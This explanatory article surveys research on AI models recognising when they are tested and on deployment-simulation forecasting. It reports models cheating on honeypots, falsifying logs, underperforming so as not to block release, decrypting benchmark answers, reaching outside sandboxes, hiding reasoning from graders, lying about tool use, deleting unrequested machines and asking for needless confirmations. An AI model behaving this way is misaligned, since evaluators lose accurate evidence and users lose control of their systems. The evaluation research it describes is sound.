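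Suppressing some of Sonnet 4.5's features, especially the one for fake or suspicious content, made the model remark on the test much less and misbehave more. In the chart Hobbhahn described, suppression moved the model towards its predecessor, Sonnet 4, on both measures. Sonnet 4.5's apparent improvement over Sonnet 4 may therefore have come partly from better recognition of tests.

This is the most direct kind of evidence that recognition affects behaviour, but it may overstate the effect. A feature for suspicious content may also help a model notice a fraudulent request from a real user. If so, suppressing it would cause more misbehaviour in real use too, and only part of the increase seen in the experiment would be due to the model no longer recognising the test.

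*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that steering a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, along the direction that separates tests from real use changed its results on three tasks. Steering of the same strength in random directions, a control for the chance that any interference would disturb the model, had none of these effects. Steering along the direction that separates tests from real use also made the model worse at telling the two apart and slightly less accurate in general.

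Researchers can also tell the model what situation it is in. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model built so that a marker in its output reveals awareness it does not put into words. Telling the model in the system prompt that the scenario was an evaluation made the marker more common, and telling it that the scenario was not an evaluation nearly eliminated the marker. Telling it that it was deployed had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. Instructions in the prompt worked better than steering.

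Neither method gives consistent results. OpenAI steered its o3 model and an earlier version using contrasting pairs of "evaluation" and "deployment" text. The models behaved better on some tests and worse on others, and in some cases steering in either direction removed the misbehaviour. OpenAI concluded that, for these models at least, the contrast between evaluation and deployment was the wrong concept to use.

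### Models that reason about their graders

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) introduces "metagaming" as an alternative concept. It means reasoning about how something outside the story of the task will check or reward the model's actions. The name comes from tabletop games, where a player metagames by using knowledge that the character would not have. A model may metagame without deciding whether it is in a test. For example, it may follow an instruction because a monitor might see it disobey, which would be a poor reason in real use too.

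The researchers studied a stage of o3's training that rewarded it for solving difficult tasks, before any safety training. During this stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model remarked that its alignment was being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although it had not trained on such tests. Such remarks stayed at zero on tests of ability, but broader reasoning about graders increased on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase, because in one scenario the share of runs with metagaming rose steadily while the amount of reasoning barely changed.

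In one experiment, the model answered questions after learning that a score above a certain level would block its deployment. Signs of test awareness became much more common over training in this version, but not when the researchers reversed the rule so that a score below the level would block deployment. This suggests that the model was responding to the incentives in the scenario as well as to its artificial look.

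Despite all this extra reasoning, the model's rate of misaligned actions went up and down during the stage with no significant overall change. Sometimes the model recognised the test but guessed wrongly what it rewarded. For example, it concluded that it should always follow instructions when the test was checking whether it would refuse dangerous ones.

Later training, including safety training, had very different effects from one scenario to another:

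| Scenario | Metagaming, before and after | Misaligned actions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| A goal tempts the model to falsify a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| A high score will block the model's deployment | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

OpenAI offers two explanations for the apparent success in the falsified-log result. The model may have learned to behave well for the right reasons, or it may have learned to stop putting its reasoning about the grader into words. We cannot tell from the remaining transcripts which is correct. OpenAI is therefore wary of penalising remarks about the grader in training, since that could hide the reasoning without removing it.

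### When the model guesses the wrong test

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six OpenAI models behave in tests and in use. The test, "Respecting warnings", checks what an agent does when it comes across a warning during a long task. Hsu and Arnesen compared the results with similar moments in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

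All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models' reasoning included statements that they were in a test in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of the test cases, against 4.6 to 23.5 per cent in real use. In the formula above, *m* appears to have been larger than *n*, and the test made the models look worse than they were.

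How often the models respected the warning depended on which test they thought they were taking. They respected it in 46.1 per cent of attempts overall, but in 61.3 per cent when they guessed correctly that the test was about respecting warnings, and in 22.8 per cent when they thought it was about resisting prompt injection. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in a web page or file, hoping an agent will obey it. A model on guard against this could easily mistake a genuine warning for a planted one and ignore it.

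These groups might differ in other ways, so Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment. Telling the agent that it was in an evaluation did not change its results significantly. Telling it the correct aim improved them substantially, and telling it a wrong aim made them substantially worse. The experiment is better evidence than the comparison with real use, because the researchers could match the cases in that comparison only approximately. But it is one test of one kind of agent, and a model might respond differently to a test with higher stakes.

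Tests of ability can also go wrong when the model recognises them. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in some cases the model recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers. A score obtained like that is weak evidence of how well the model searches. A model that believed a high score would block its release might instead do badly on purpose, and its score would then understate its ability.

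### The newest models

Developers usually release a model with a system card, a document that describes their tests of it. The cards for the models released in November 2026 report more awareness of being tested than those for their predecessors. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI as writing that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are one underlying model with different safeguards, voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic said that this suspicion made the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

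Anthropic also checks whether a model recognises a test without saying so. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a real choice. According to cheema, who cites the system card, Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 per cent of the transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

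Those percentages show that awareness shaped a choice, but not whether it made the choice better or worse. cheema objects that the card gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of the effect, so a reader cannot tell how far to adjust the rest of its safety results. The objection is fair, because the formula needs the difference between *m* and *n*, while the card gives something close to *a*, and only for audit scenarios.

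*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes one outside test that used a honeypot, a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in 7 per cent when peralice added a line at the start of the prompt to say that the environment belonged to a benchmark that measures agents' behaviour. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 per cent.

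The drop for Fable 5.2 does not necessarily contradict Hsu and Arnesen's finding that a bare statement of being in an evaluation changed little, because peralice's line also hinted at the aim. It said that the benchmark measures behaviour, from which a model can infer that cheating would count against it.

Across peralice's whole set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 per cent of the time and Opus 5.5, the next best, about 30 per cent. Judged by those averages alone, Fable looks much more honest, but it exploited a flawed grader on an ordinary programming task. peralice did the work in a couple of days, ran the added-line comparison on a single environment, and called the results very tentative.

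### What test results are still worth

Hobbhahn is more pessimistic, arguing that safety evaluations are now much weaker evidence of a model's true behaviour. In the experiments covered by the talk, suppressing the model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, and strengthening that awareness reduced it. Hobbhahn also sees no clear remedy that avoids the risk of making awareness harder to detect. Anthropic has sometimes acted on the same worry. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it withheld the full results of scenarios that tempted the model into blackmail, murder or framing someone for a crime, because the model often remarked that the scenarios were tests. Anthropic said it did not trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in similar real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025).

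Those who think the tests are still useful point out that models often behave much the same when they recognize a test. In June 2026 the system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reported that the model voiced awareness of being tested much more than earlier models did. Its internal state largely distinguished tests from real use, yet Anthropic had seen "only modest behavioral effects". The main problem with this reassurance is that it predates a model, released five months later, in which peralice found a large effect.

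Models also still misbehave in tests. In its Siren test, Anthropic gives an agent a routine task in a sandbox, a closed computing environment, which it has deliberately weakened, with something useful just outside. According to Anthropic's announcement, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026), recent Claude models looked for, tried to reach or reached things outside the sandbox 21 to 32 per cent of the time in more than 1,700 scenarios, though they rarely misused what they found. When the system prompt described the sandbox and its rules, the figure fell to about 2 per cent or less. If recognising a test always made models cautious, Siren should have found much less of this behaviour.

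Anthropic researcher Oscar O'Rahilly has said that Claude may keep to limits better when it believes a situation is real, the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* (2026). In 2025, Abdelnabi and Salem raised the related possibility that a model may comply more readily with a harmful request if it thinks doing so will have no real consequences.

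The pessimists could answer that newer models look safer because they are better at spotting traps. Anthropic's figures allow a rough check of this. The last column of the table comes from another test with a weakened sandbox, and gives the share of scenarios in which the model used files or passwords from outside the sandbox.

| Model | Awareness shaped a choice, in audits | Used something outside the sandbox |
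|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% | 21% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% | 3.1% |

Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 had almost the same awareness score, but Mythos 5.1 went outside the sandbox six times as often. So awareness, at least as the audits measure it, does not explain most of the improvement. Anthropic credits additional training against such behaviour, which fits the figures better. This evidence is limited because the models may recognise sandbox scenarios more or less easily than audit scenarios, and the comparison covers only three models.

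As with the programming benchmarks, a failure is usually stronger evidence than a pass, because a model that misbehaves when it suspects observation has shown at least that it can misbehave. But Hsu and Arnesen's models failed partly because they had misunderstood the test, so failures do not reliably show how often a model will misbehave in real use either. Test scores can still rank models. In OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, the models that did better on the warnings test also tended to do better in real use. METR defends using programming benchmarks to rank models in the same way. Such rankings are least reliable when one model recognises tests much more often than another.

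As a compromise, *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes keeping the test but narrowing the claim drawn from it. A developer would estimate how far behaviour differs between tests and deployment, then claim only what the evidence supports under those conditions. For Fable 5.2, the claim might be that the model seldom cheats when it believes a benchmark is measuring its behaviour, rather than that it seldom cheats in general. The procedure does not guarantee that a model is safe, and the paper names an audit of a leading model, done together with its developer, as the most urgent next step.

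### How a model differs from a defeat device

Volkswagen's engineers chose the signals that identified a test, wrote the rule that switched the car's settings, and knew what both settings did. Fable 5.2 cheats less when a prompt mentions a benchmark, but this behaviour emerged from training without anyone writing a rule for it. The model's developers have to discover it by experiment, much as outsiders do. Deliberate fraud is therefore a poor explanation for most evaluation awareness, but a company is still responsible if it publishes a score that it has reason to think misleading.

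The defeat device was also designed only to make the car look cleaner, so investigators who suspect one know which way the official figure is wrong. A model's response to a test depends on which behavior it infers the test rewards, and that inference can be wrong, so awareness of the test may make the model look better in one evaluation and worse in another. AI evaluators therefore have to measure the direction of the error as well as its size.

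The road test exposed Volkswagen's software because the few fixed signals the software looked for were absent on the road. An AI model can pick up on almost any sign that a situation is artificial, such as a tool that returns inconsistent answers or an obstacle that seems too convenient. OpenAI warns that an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify as a test. A road test that caught the 2009 Jetta would catch an identical car years later, but AI evaluators have to keep improving their tests as the models improve.

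The remedies also differ. Once Volkswagen had admitted what its software did, regulators could require changes and retest the cars, and the EPA approved modifications for one group of models at a time in 2017 and 2018. An AI developer has no equivalent code to remove. It can train a model to behave consistently, but it needs another test to check the result, and the model may detect that test too.

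## Building tests from real use

After Artemis I, NASA used measurements from the flight to make its heating tests more accurate. AI developers have much more data from real use, because people have millions of conversations with one model before the next is ready. A developer can take some of those conversations, have the new model answer in place of the old one, and count how often its answers go wrong. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation.

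The conversations already have roughly the mix of requests that users send. They contain few signs of a test, because most of the people who wrote them just wanted help. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried the method on OpenAI's GPT-5 series in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

### How a deployment simulation works

1. The developer removes identifying details from recent conversations with the current model and picks user messages from them at random.
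2. It cuts each conversation off just after the chosen message, which removes the current model's reply and everything later.
3. The candidate model, the one awaiting release, writes the next reply in a copy of the real product's environment.
4. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. The developer adds any it finds to the list, freezes the grading instructions for each kind, and counts. These counts are the forecast, and the developer can use them to decide whether to release the model.
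5. After release, the developer runs the same graders on the new model's real replies and compares the two sets of counts.

Call the candidate model X and the current model Y. Williams and colleagues write X → Y for X's replies to conversations that people held with Y, so the arrow runs from the model that answers to the model whose users supplied the conversations. For any category of misbehaviour:

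- r(X → Y) is the forecast, the share of replayed replies that the grader puts in that category;
- r(X) is the realised rate, the share of X's real replies that the same grader puts there after release.

The error is the larger of the forecast rate and the true rate divided by the smaller. A forecast of half or twice the true rate has an error of 2.

With GPT-5.4 as the candidate and GPT-5.2 as the current model, 17.9 of every 100,000 GPT-5.2 replies in real use fell into the hateful content category. When GPT-5.4 answered GPT-5.2's users, the rate was r(5.4 → 5.2) = 25.1 per 100,000. After release, r(5.4) was 39.0. The rate rose, as forecast, but the forecast was too low by a factor of 39.0/25.1, or about 1.6. A forecast that the rate would stay at 17.9 would have been too low by a factor of 2.2.

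### What OpenAI forecast, and when

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. A GPT-5 model graded the last reply in each conversation against 20 categories. Eleven were kinds of forbidden content, such as harassment or unsafe answers about self-harm. Most of the other nine were kinds of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished work the model had not done.

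The team registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The main analysis uses these later forecasts, which were blind to the results but not strictly pre-deployment.

After seeing the results, Williams and colleagues found two mistakes in the figures they were using for comparison. One was the number for GPT-5.2, which they had entered as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Correcting the mistakes made the simulation look worse, and the paper gives the results from before and after the corrections.

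### How accurate the forecasts were

The table shows rates for seven of the 20 categories, in replies per 100,000. "Confirmation hacking" means the model asks the user for needless confirmation instead of doing the task. "Calculator hacking" means the model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

| Category | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
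|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Confirmation hacking | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 across all the releases and a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and realised rates on a logarithmic scale. Because some categories are hundreds of times more common than others, just copying the last model's rates would probably have given a high correlation too.

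A developer may mainly want to know whether a problem will become more or less common. The researchers compared simulation with the difficult prompts that OpenAI reports in its system cards, which are real requests that earlier models had answered badly and cover only forbidden content. Over the releases of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rate in a category of forbidden content changed by a factor of 1.5 or more 13 times. Simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92 per cent), and the difficult prompts seven (54 per cent). For GPT-5.4 alone, simulation was right about all four changes and the difficult prompts about two.

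Three of the six misses by the difficult prompts were on extremism. No model had failed any of those prompts, so the results showed no change in either direction, and the researchers counted each tie as a miss. This is a weakness of a fixed set of prompts, which cannot detect a change when every model passes. But it also means the gap between the two methods depends on a handful of cases. Over all 27 changes, large and small, simulation was right 20 times and the difficult prompts 16 times.

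Simulation did not beat the simplest forecast, which is that every rate will stay the same. It was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The score measures how surprising the real counts would be to someone who believed the forecast. For a rare behaviour with forecast rate p and realised rate q, the penalty is approximately p − q × ln p, and lower is better. For hate, the simulation's penalty minus that of the no-change forecast, per 100,000 replies, is:

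(25.1 − 17.9) − 39.0 × ln(25.1/17.9) = −6.0

The minus sign means that simulation did better. The differences across all 20 categories add up to +64.6, and three categories account for nearly all of it. Simulation did worse by 99.6 on fabricated facts and by 57.0 on calculator hacking, and better by 97.4 on lying about tools. The other 17 add up to +5.4. Chance differences in one of those three categories could have reversed the result, so it is weak evidence in either direction.

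Simulation was closer than the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only three of the nine steadier ones. OpenAI emphasises the first result, and large changes are the ones a developer most needs to know about. But the comparison selects those 11 categories by their outcome, and the no-change forecast is by definition wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in each of them. A developer looking at a forecast before release doesn't know which categories will change that much.

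A statistician can also use the difficult prompts to forecast the rate itself, by fitting a line through the scores and real rates of the three earlier models. Simulation was more accurate than these forecasts in six of nine categories. For example, GPT-5.4 gave no bad answers to the difficult prompts about non-violent crime, so the fitted line predicted a rate in use of 0.7 per 100,000. The simulation predicted 12.0, and the actual rate was 11.4.

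The audit for unlisted misbehaviour has had only one real test, calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. When the researchers later simulated that release, the audit found it. But they already knew about it, and it was fairly common, so this is limited evidence that the audit would catch something subtler. For GPT-5.4, the audit of real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour that the forecast had missed.

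### Where the errors came from

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, which occurred about 21 times as often as predicted. Chance cannot explain the error. At the forecast rate of 1.7 per 100,000, a sample of 200,000 replies, about as many as the study took from GPT-5.2's conversations, would contain three or four cases. At the actual rate, it would contain about 70.

Two things could have gone wrong. GPT-5.4's users may have held different conversations from GPT-5.2's, or the replay may have been an imperfect copy of ChatGPT. After release, the researchers could separate the two causes by having GPT-5.4 replay its own users' conversations. The total error then splits into two factors:

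r(5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.2) = [r(5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.2)]

The model is the same within each bracket. Only the environment changes in the first and only the conversations change in the second, so any difference comes from that one factor. The two differences can cancel out, so a forecast may be accurate despite containing two errors.

The environment caused most of the large errors. With a perfect copy of it, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so for calculator hacking the environment must have contributed a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect the main cause was running the model through different software from the kind that serves ChatGPT's users. They say they have since corrected this. Boeing's test of Starliner's thrusters failed in a similar way, because the emulator differed from the real controller.

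This is encouraging for the method, because engineers can improve a copy of their own product more easily than they can predict what people will ask next year. The researchers also found that they should have used only the newest conversations. Rates often varied more from week to week with one model than from one model to the next, partly because OpenAI changed the product while the model was in use.

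### Whether replayed conversations look like tests

Evaluation awareness should be lower when the test consists of real conversations. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each transcript came from real use or a test. They searched the model's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for metagaming, or reasoning about its graders. The standard tests included both alignment tests and tests of ability, such as SWE-bench and a mathematics competition.

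| Measure | Real use | Replayed | Standard tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript judged to be a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning says that this is an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

The copy of GPT-5.2 mostly recognised the standard tests by obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests often involved people who were informally trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

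The replayed conversations are far closer to real use than any of the standard tests. But in this experiment, GPT-5.2 replayed conversations that people had held with GPT-5.2. In an actual forecast, a new model continues a conversation whose earlier replies came from an older model. The new model might notice that those replies don't read like its own, and this experiment can't show whether it does.

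### Imitating an agent's tools

Replaying a chat takes little more than the text, but a programming agent may use its tools hundreds of times in a session, and what it does next depends on the files, servers and error messages it finds. Those will have changed by the time anyone replays the session. The developer also can't let an unreleased model work on live systems, because it might cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

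OpenAI's solution is to have a second model imitate the tools. When the agent issues a command, the second model writes the response that the real tool would probably have given. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's own staff had used GPT-5.4 in Codex, with GPT-5.5 as the new agent. They gave the imitator four kinds of help:

- **The original session.** If the new agent repeats a command, it can get the same result. This also reproduces temporary faults, such as a service that was down that day, which matter because unexpected errors often lead to misbehaviour.
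- **The code as it was at the time**, in a closed container where the imitator can run the agent's commands and return what happens.
- **A database of past commands and responses** from other sessions, to show what a given tool's output usually looks like.
- **Read-only access to network services**, so that the imitator can look things up without changing anything.

A GPT-5.4 model then compared the real and simulated endings of the same session, in random order, and picked the one it thought was real. When the simulator had no extra help, the judge picked the simulated ending 11.6 per cent of the time. With all four kinds of help, that rose to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Each kind of help improved the result separately, and the gains added up. A simulator that has to invent a file's contents will probably get some detail wrong, and letting it open the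 file avoids this.

A judge's failure to tell simulated sessions from real ones is strong evidence of realism only if the judge is good at the task. This judge was the same model as the imitator, and the team had tuned the imitator's instructions against it, though they had also tuned the judge's instructions against the imitator. When OpenAI repeated the comparison for a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with that model as the judge, it took the simulated session for the real one 42 per cent of the time. A better check is whether the model misbehaves at the same rate in simulated sessions as in real ones. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions with simulated tools, the rates were only just within the margin of error of the real ones.

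Companies with less to spend can use a simpler version. According to *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), the digital bank Nubank screens its customer-service agents with made-up tool responses in the same format as the real ones. A batch of 100 conversations takes less than ten minutes. The screen has caught failed tool calls and a server without the software for reading tool calls. Nubank uses it as a development aid and still bases release decisions on live results.

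### Using the forecasts at release

OpenAI now includes simulations in its system cards. For GPT-5.5, it replayed recent conversations with GPT-5.4 and warned that both the traffic and its own processing change over time. In the system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI acknowledged that it had since changed the simulation too much to fairly check the GPT-5.5 forecasts against what happened, so it skipped the fifth step for GPT-5.5. OpenAI promised to make the check possible in future, and it needs to, because an unchecked forecast, like a benchmark score, has not been compared with real use.

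OpenAI was able to roughly check the forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol's use inside the company. Simulation suggested that the model would take seriously unwanted actions, meaning ones that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, more often than GPT-5.5. Deleting data without permission is one example. When OpenAI monitored its staff's real use, it saw an increase of similar size, though such actions remained rare. In one case the model could not find three virtual machines that a user had told it to delete, so it ran the clean-up on three others.

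For the next model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a replay of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, in which Astra received about 53 per cent fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's purpose-built tests showed a larger improvement. In the test of whether agents respect warnings, for example, the failure rate fell from 64 to 19 per cent. The two methods measure different behaviour, but users have better grounds to expect Astra to be about twice as careful in everyday work than more than three times as careful. Even that estimate applies best to OpenAI's staff, because the card notes that outside customers use the model differently.

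### What a replay leaves out

A replay uses requests that people made to an older model, so it misses the new things people will ask for when a new model can do more. New products, news events and school terms also change what people ask. Weighting the sample cannot add requests that no one has made yet. In its internal simulation for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI partly addressed this by including sessions in which staff had used an early version of that model. GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 were fairly small steps, so the good results for those releases do not show how well the method would work for a large one.

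The replay also stops after one reply, so the candidate model never has to continue from its own earlier answers, and the user never reacts to them. Benchmarks built on recorded conversations have the same weakness. The researchers say that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts in early experiments. This may hold for the forbidden content and small dishonesties they count, but it is less reassuring for an agent that works alone for hours.

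Privacy rules narrow the sample further. The ChatGPT study used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out business customers, temporary chats, API traffic, and, for technical reasons, conversations with attached files. The forecasts and the later checks both used this sample, so their agreement does not show how the model behaves outside it.

A grader that misses half the cases of some misbehaviour will probably miss about half in both the forecast and the check, so the two will agree on a rate that is half the true one. Many of the categories also depend on reading the model's reasoning, for example to see whether it knew that a claim was false. A model that wrote less in its reasoning could therefore look more honest without being so. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in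 its reasoning, and the flags in the Astra simulation came from a grader that read that reasoning. Some of the 53 per cent drop could therefore be misbehaviour that the grader no longer detects. This is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because Astra also did better on tests that look at what the model does. On one honeypot, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4 per cent of runs and Astra never did.

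Simulation is also no use for very rare events. OpenAI does not expect to measure anything with it that happens less often than about once in 200,000 messages.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Only the developer has its users' conversations, so only the developer can run this test in full. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) instead used WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators gave people free access to the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish the transcripts.

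Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with recent OpenAI models and compared the rates with those in real ChatGPT use. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the average error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent conversations. Forecasts from WildChat were right about which of two models would have the lower rate in a category 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking in the old conversations at about the rate seen in real use. But the errors could be large, with 95 per cent of the forecasts falling within a factor of about 11 of the real rates.

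WildChat is weakest where use has changed most. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have no more than two user messages, and 3 per cent contain only a greeting. In the six categories most connected with agents' work, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times larger than in the other categories.

Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. Without that reasoning, the average error for the misalignment categories rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, but for concealed uncertainty it roughly tripled. A grader can see from the answer alone that a model was wrong, but usually not that its reasoning contained doubts that the answer left out.

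The researchers also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies, by having a GPT-5.4 model check each reply for misalignment. Among the 11 models that had also been tested with Petri, 53 of the 55 pairs were in the same order as in Petri's results. Petri is a tool from Anthropic in which one AI model, the auditor, invents a scenario and plays the user and the tools while another model responds. It looks for serious misbehaviour such as deception or sabotage, so it is odd that ordinary chats from 2023 gave nearly the same ranking. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may be measuring how well-behaved a model is in general. If so, Petri's overall score is a weaker measure of the rare, serious failures it was designed to find. They also cannot rule out that an OpenAI judge favours OpenAI's models, because the second judge they tried, which gave nearly the same order, was also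 from OpenAI.

### Making invented scenarios more realistic

A sample of ordinary conversations is unlikely to include one in which a model could sabotage a power station. Evaluators have to invent that scenario to test what a model would do, and models often detect that it is invented. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested two ways to make Petri's scenarios more convincing.

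The main measure is the realism win rate. The tested model compares two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and picks the more realistic one. The win rate is the share of pairs in which it picks the audit, so 50 per cent would mean that it cannot tell them apart.

In critique refinement, the auditor drafts its next move, such as a user's message or a tool's response. A copy of the tested model explains what makes the draft look artificial, the auditor rewrites it, and another copy chooses the version that looks more like real use. In the main experiments, four drafts each go through two rounds of this process at every turn, and a knockout tournament then selects one of the four results.

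The second method, DISH, runs the tested model inside the software that programmers use with it, such as Claude Code or Codex. The model sees the real system prompt and tool descriptions. DISH intercepts the messages between the software and the model, so the auditor still controls the scenario.

| Model tested | 149 general scenarios: plain Petri → critique refinement | 24 coding scenarios: plain Petri → DISH |
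|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% → 26% | 9% → 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% → 7% | 2% → 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% → 6% | 0.1% → 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% → 23% | 1% → 3% |

Both methods helped, but the newest models still recognised nearly every audit. DISH's gains were statistically significant only for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Critique refinement made models remark on the test less often, but DISH did not.

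On the 24 coding scenarios, the two methods together worked better than either alone for every model. GPT-5.5 went from 3 per cent with DISH to 9 per cent with both. Those scenarios are dramatic, though, with chances to escape or to sabotage a competitor. The researchers then gave the auditor the opening message from each of 50 real Claude Code sessions and had it recreate the rest. On these sessions, the combination was not consistently better than the stronger single method, and even the best single method left Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 below 20 per cent. Ahlqvist and colleagues don't know why the gains did not add up. Both methods may correct much the same flaws on everyday tasks, but the experiment is not enough to tell.

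The more realistic scenarios also changed what the models did. In one audit, the model is a shopping assistant for an illegal drug market. In the plain version, the system prompt makes this explicit and the user asks directly for MDMA. Every model refused. In the refined version, the prompt reads like an ordinary online shop's, and the user chats about sellers' reviews. Sonnet 4.6 ran the search, returned a ranked list of sellers, and objected only one turn later. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 still refused.

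Across all the scenarios, critique refinement brought out more worrying behaviour in Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 but less in GPT-5.5. Much of GPT-5.5's misbehaviour in the plain audits was drastic, such as reporting its operator to a regulator, and it seldom went that far in the realistic scenarios. A plain audit can therefore make one model look safer than it is and another look more dangerous, as happened with OpenAI's warnings test.

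Making a scenario more realistic tends to move it away from what the auditor set out to test. This drift was worst for GPT-5.5, which mentioned the aim of the audit in only 9 per cent of its criticisms, compared with 49 per cent for Opus 4.8. Critique refinement also takes a lot of computing. When the researchers used a similar amount of computing on longer audits with more attempts, they found more misbehaviour, but in less believable scenarios. An evaluator who thinks a model isn't yet gaming its tests might reasonably prefer the longer audits.

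Critique refinement also lets the tested model help write its own test. A model that wanted to pass could steer the auditor towards harmless scenarios while appearing to make them more realistic. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of this in the models' reasoning and think they would notice it in current models. An evaluator could avoid the risk by using a different model as the critic, but that model would be a poorer guide to what the tested model finds suspicious.

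## What can be learned only in use

Even a large deployment simulation misses the rarest failures, and most evaluations are much smaller. Some faults will therefore first appear in use, however realistic the testing, and developers have to plan for them.

### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a system fails on a share p of its trials, and the result of one trial does not affect another. The chance that n trials all pass is (1 − p)^n. To find an upper limit on p with 95 per cent confidence, statisticians look for the value at which such a clean run would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

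(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

By the statisticians' rule of three, if 300 trials all pass, the failure rate could still be about 1 per cent, and if 3,000 pass, it could be about 0.1 per cent.

These limits can still allow many failures when a system is widely used. If a developer tests a model on a million conversations without a failure, the failure rate is probably no higher than 3 in a million. At that rate, a billion conversations would contain about 3,000 failures.

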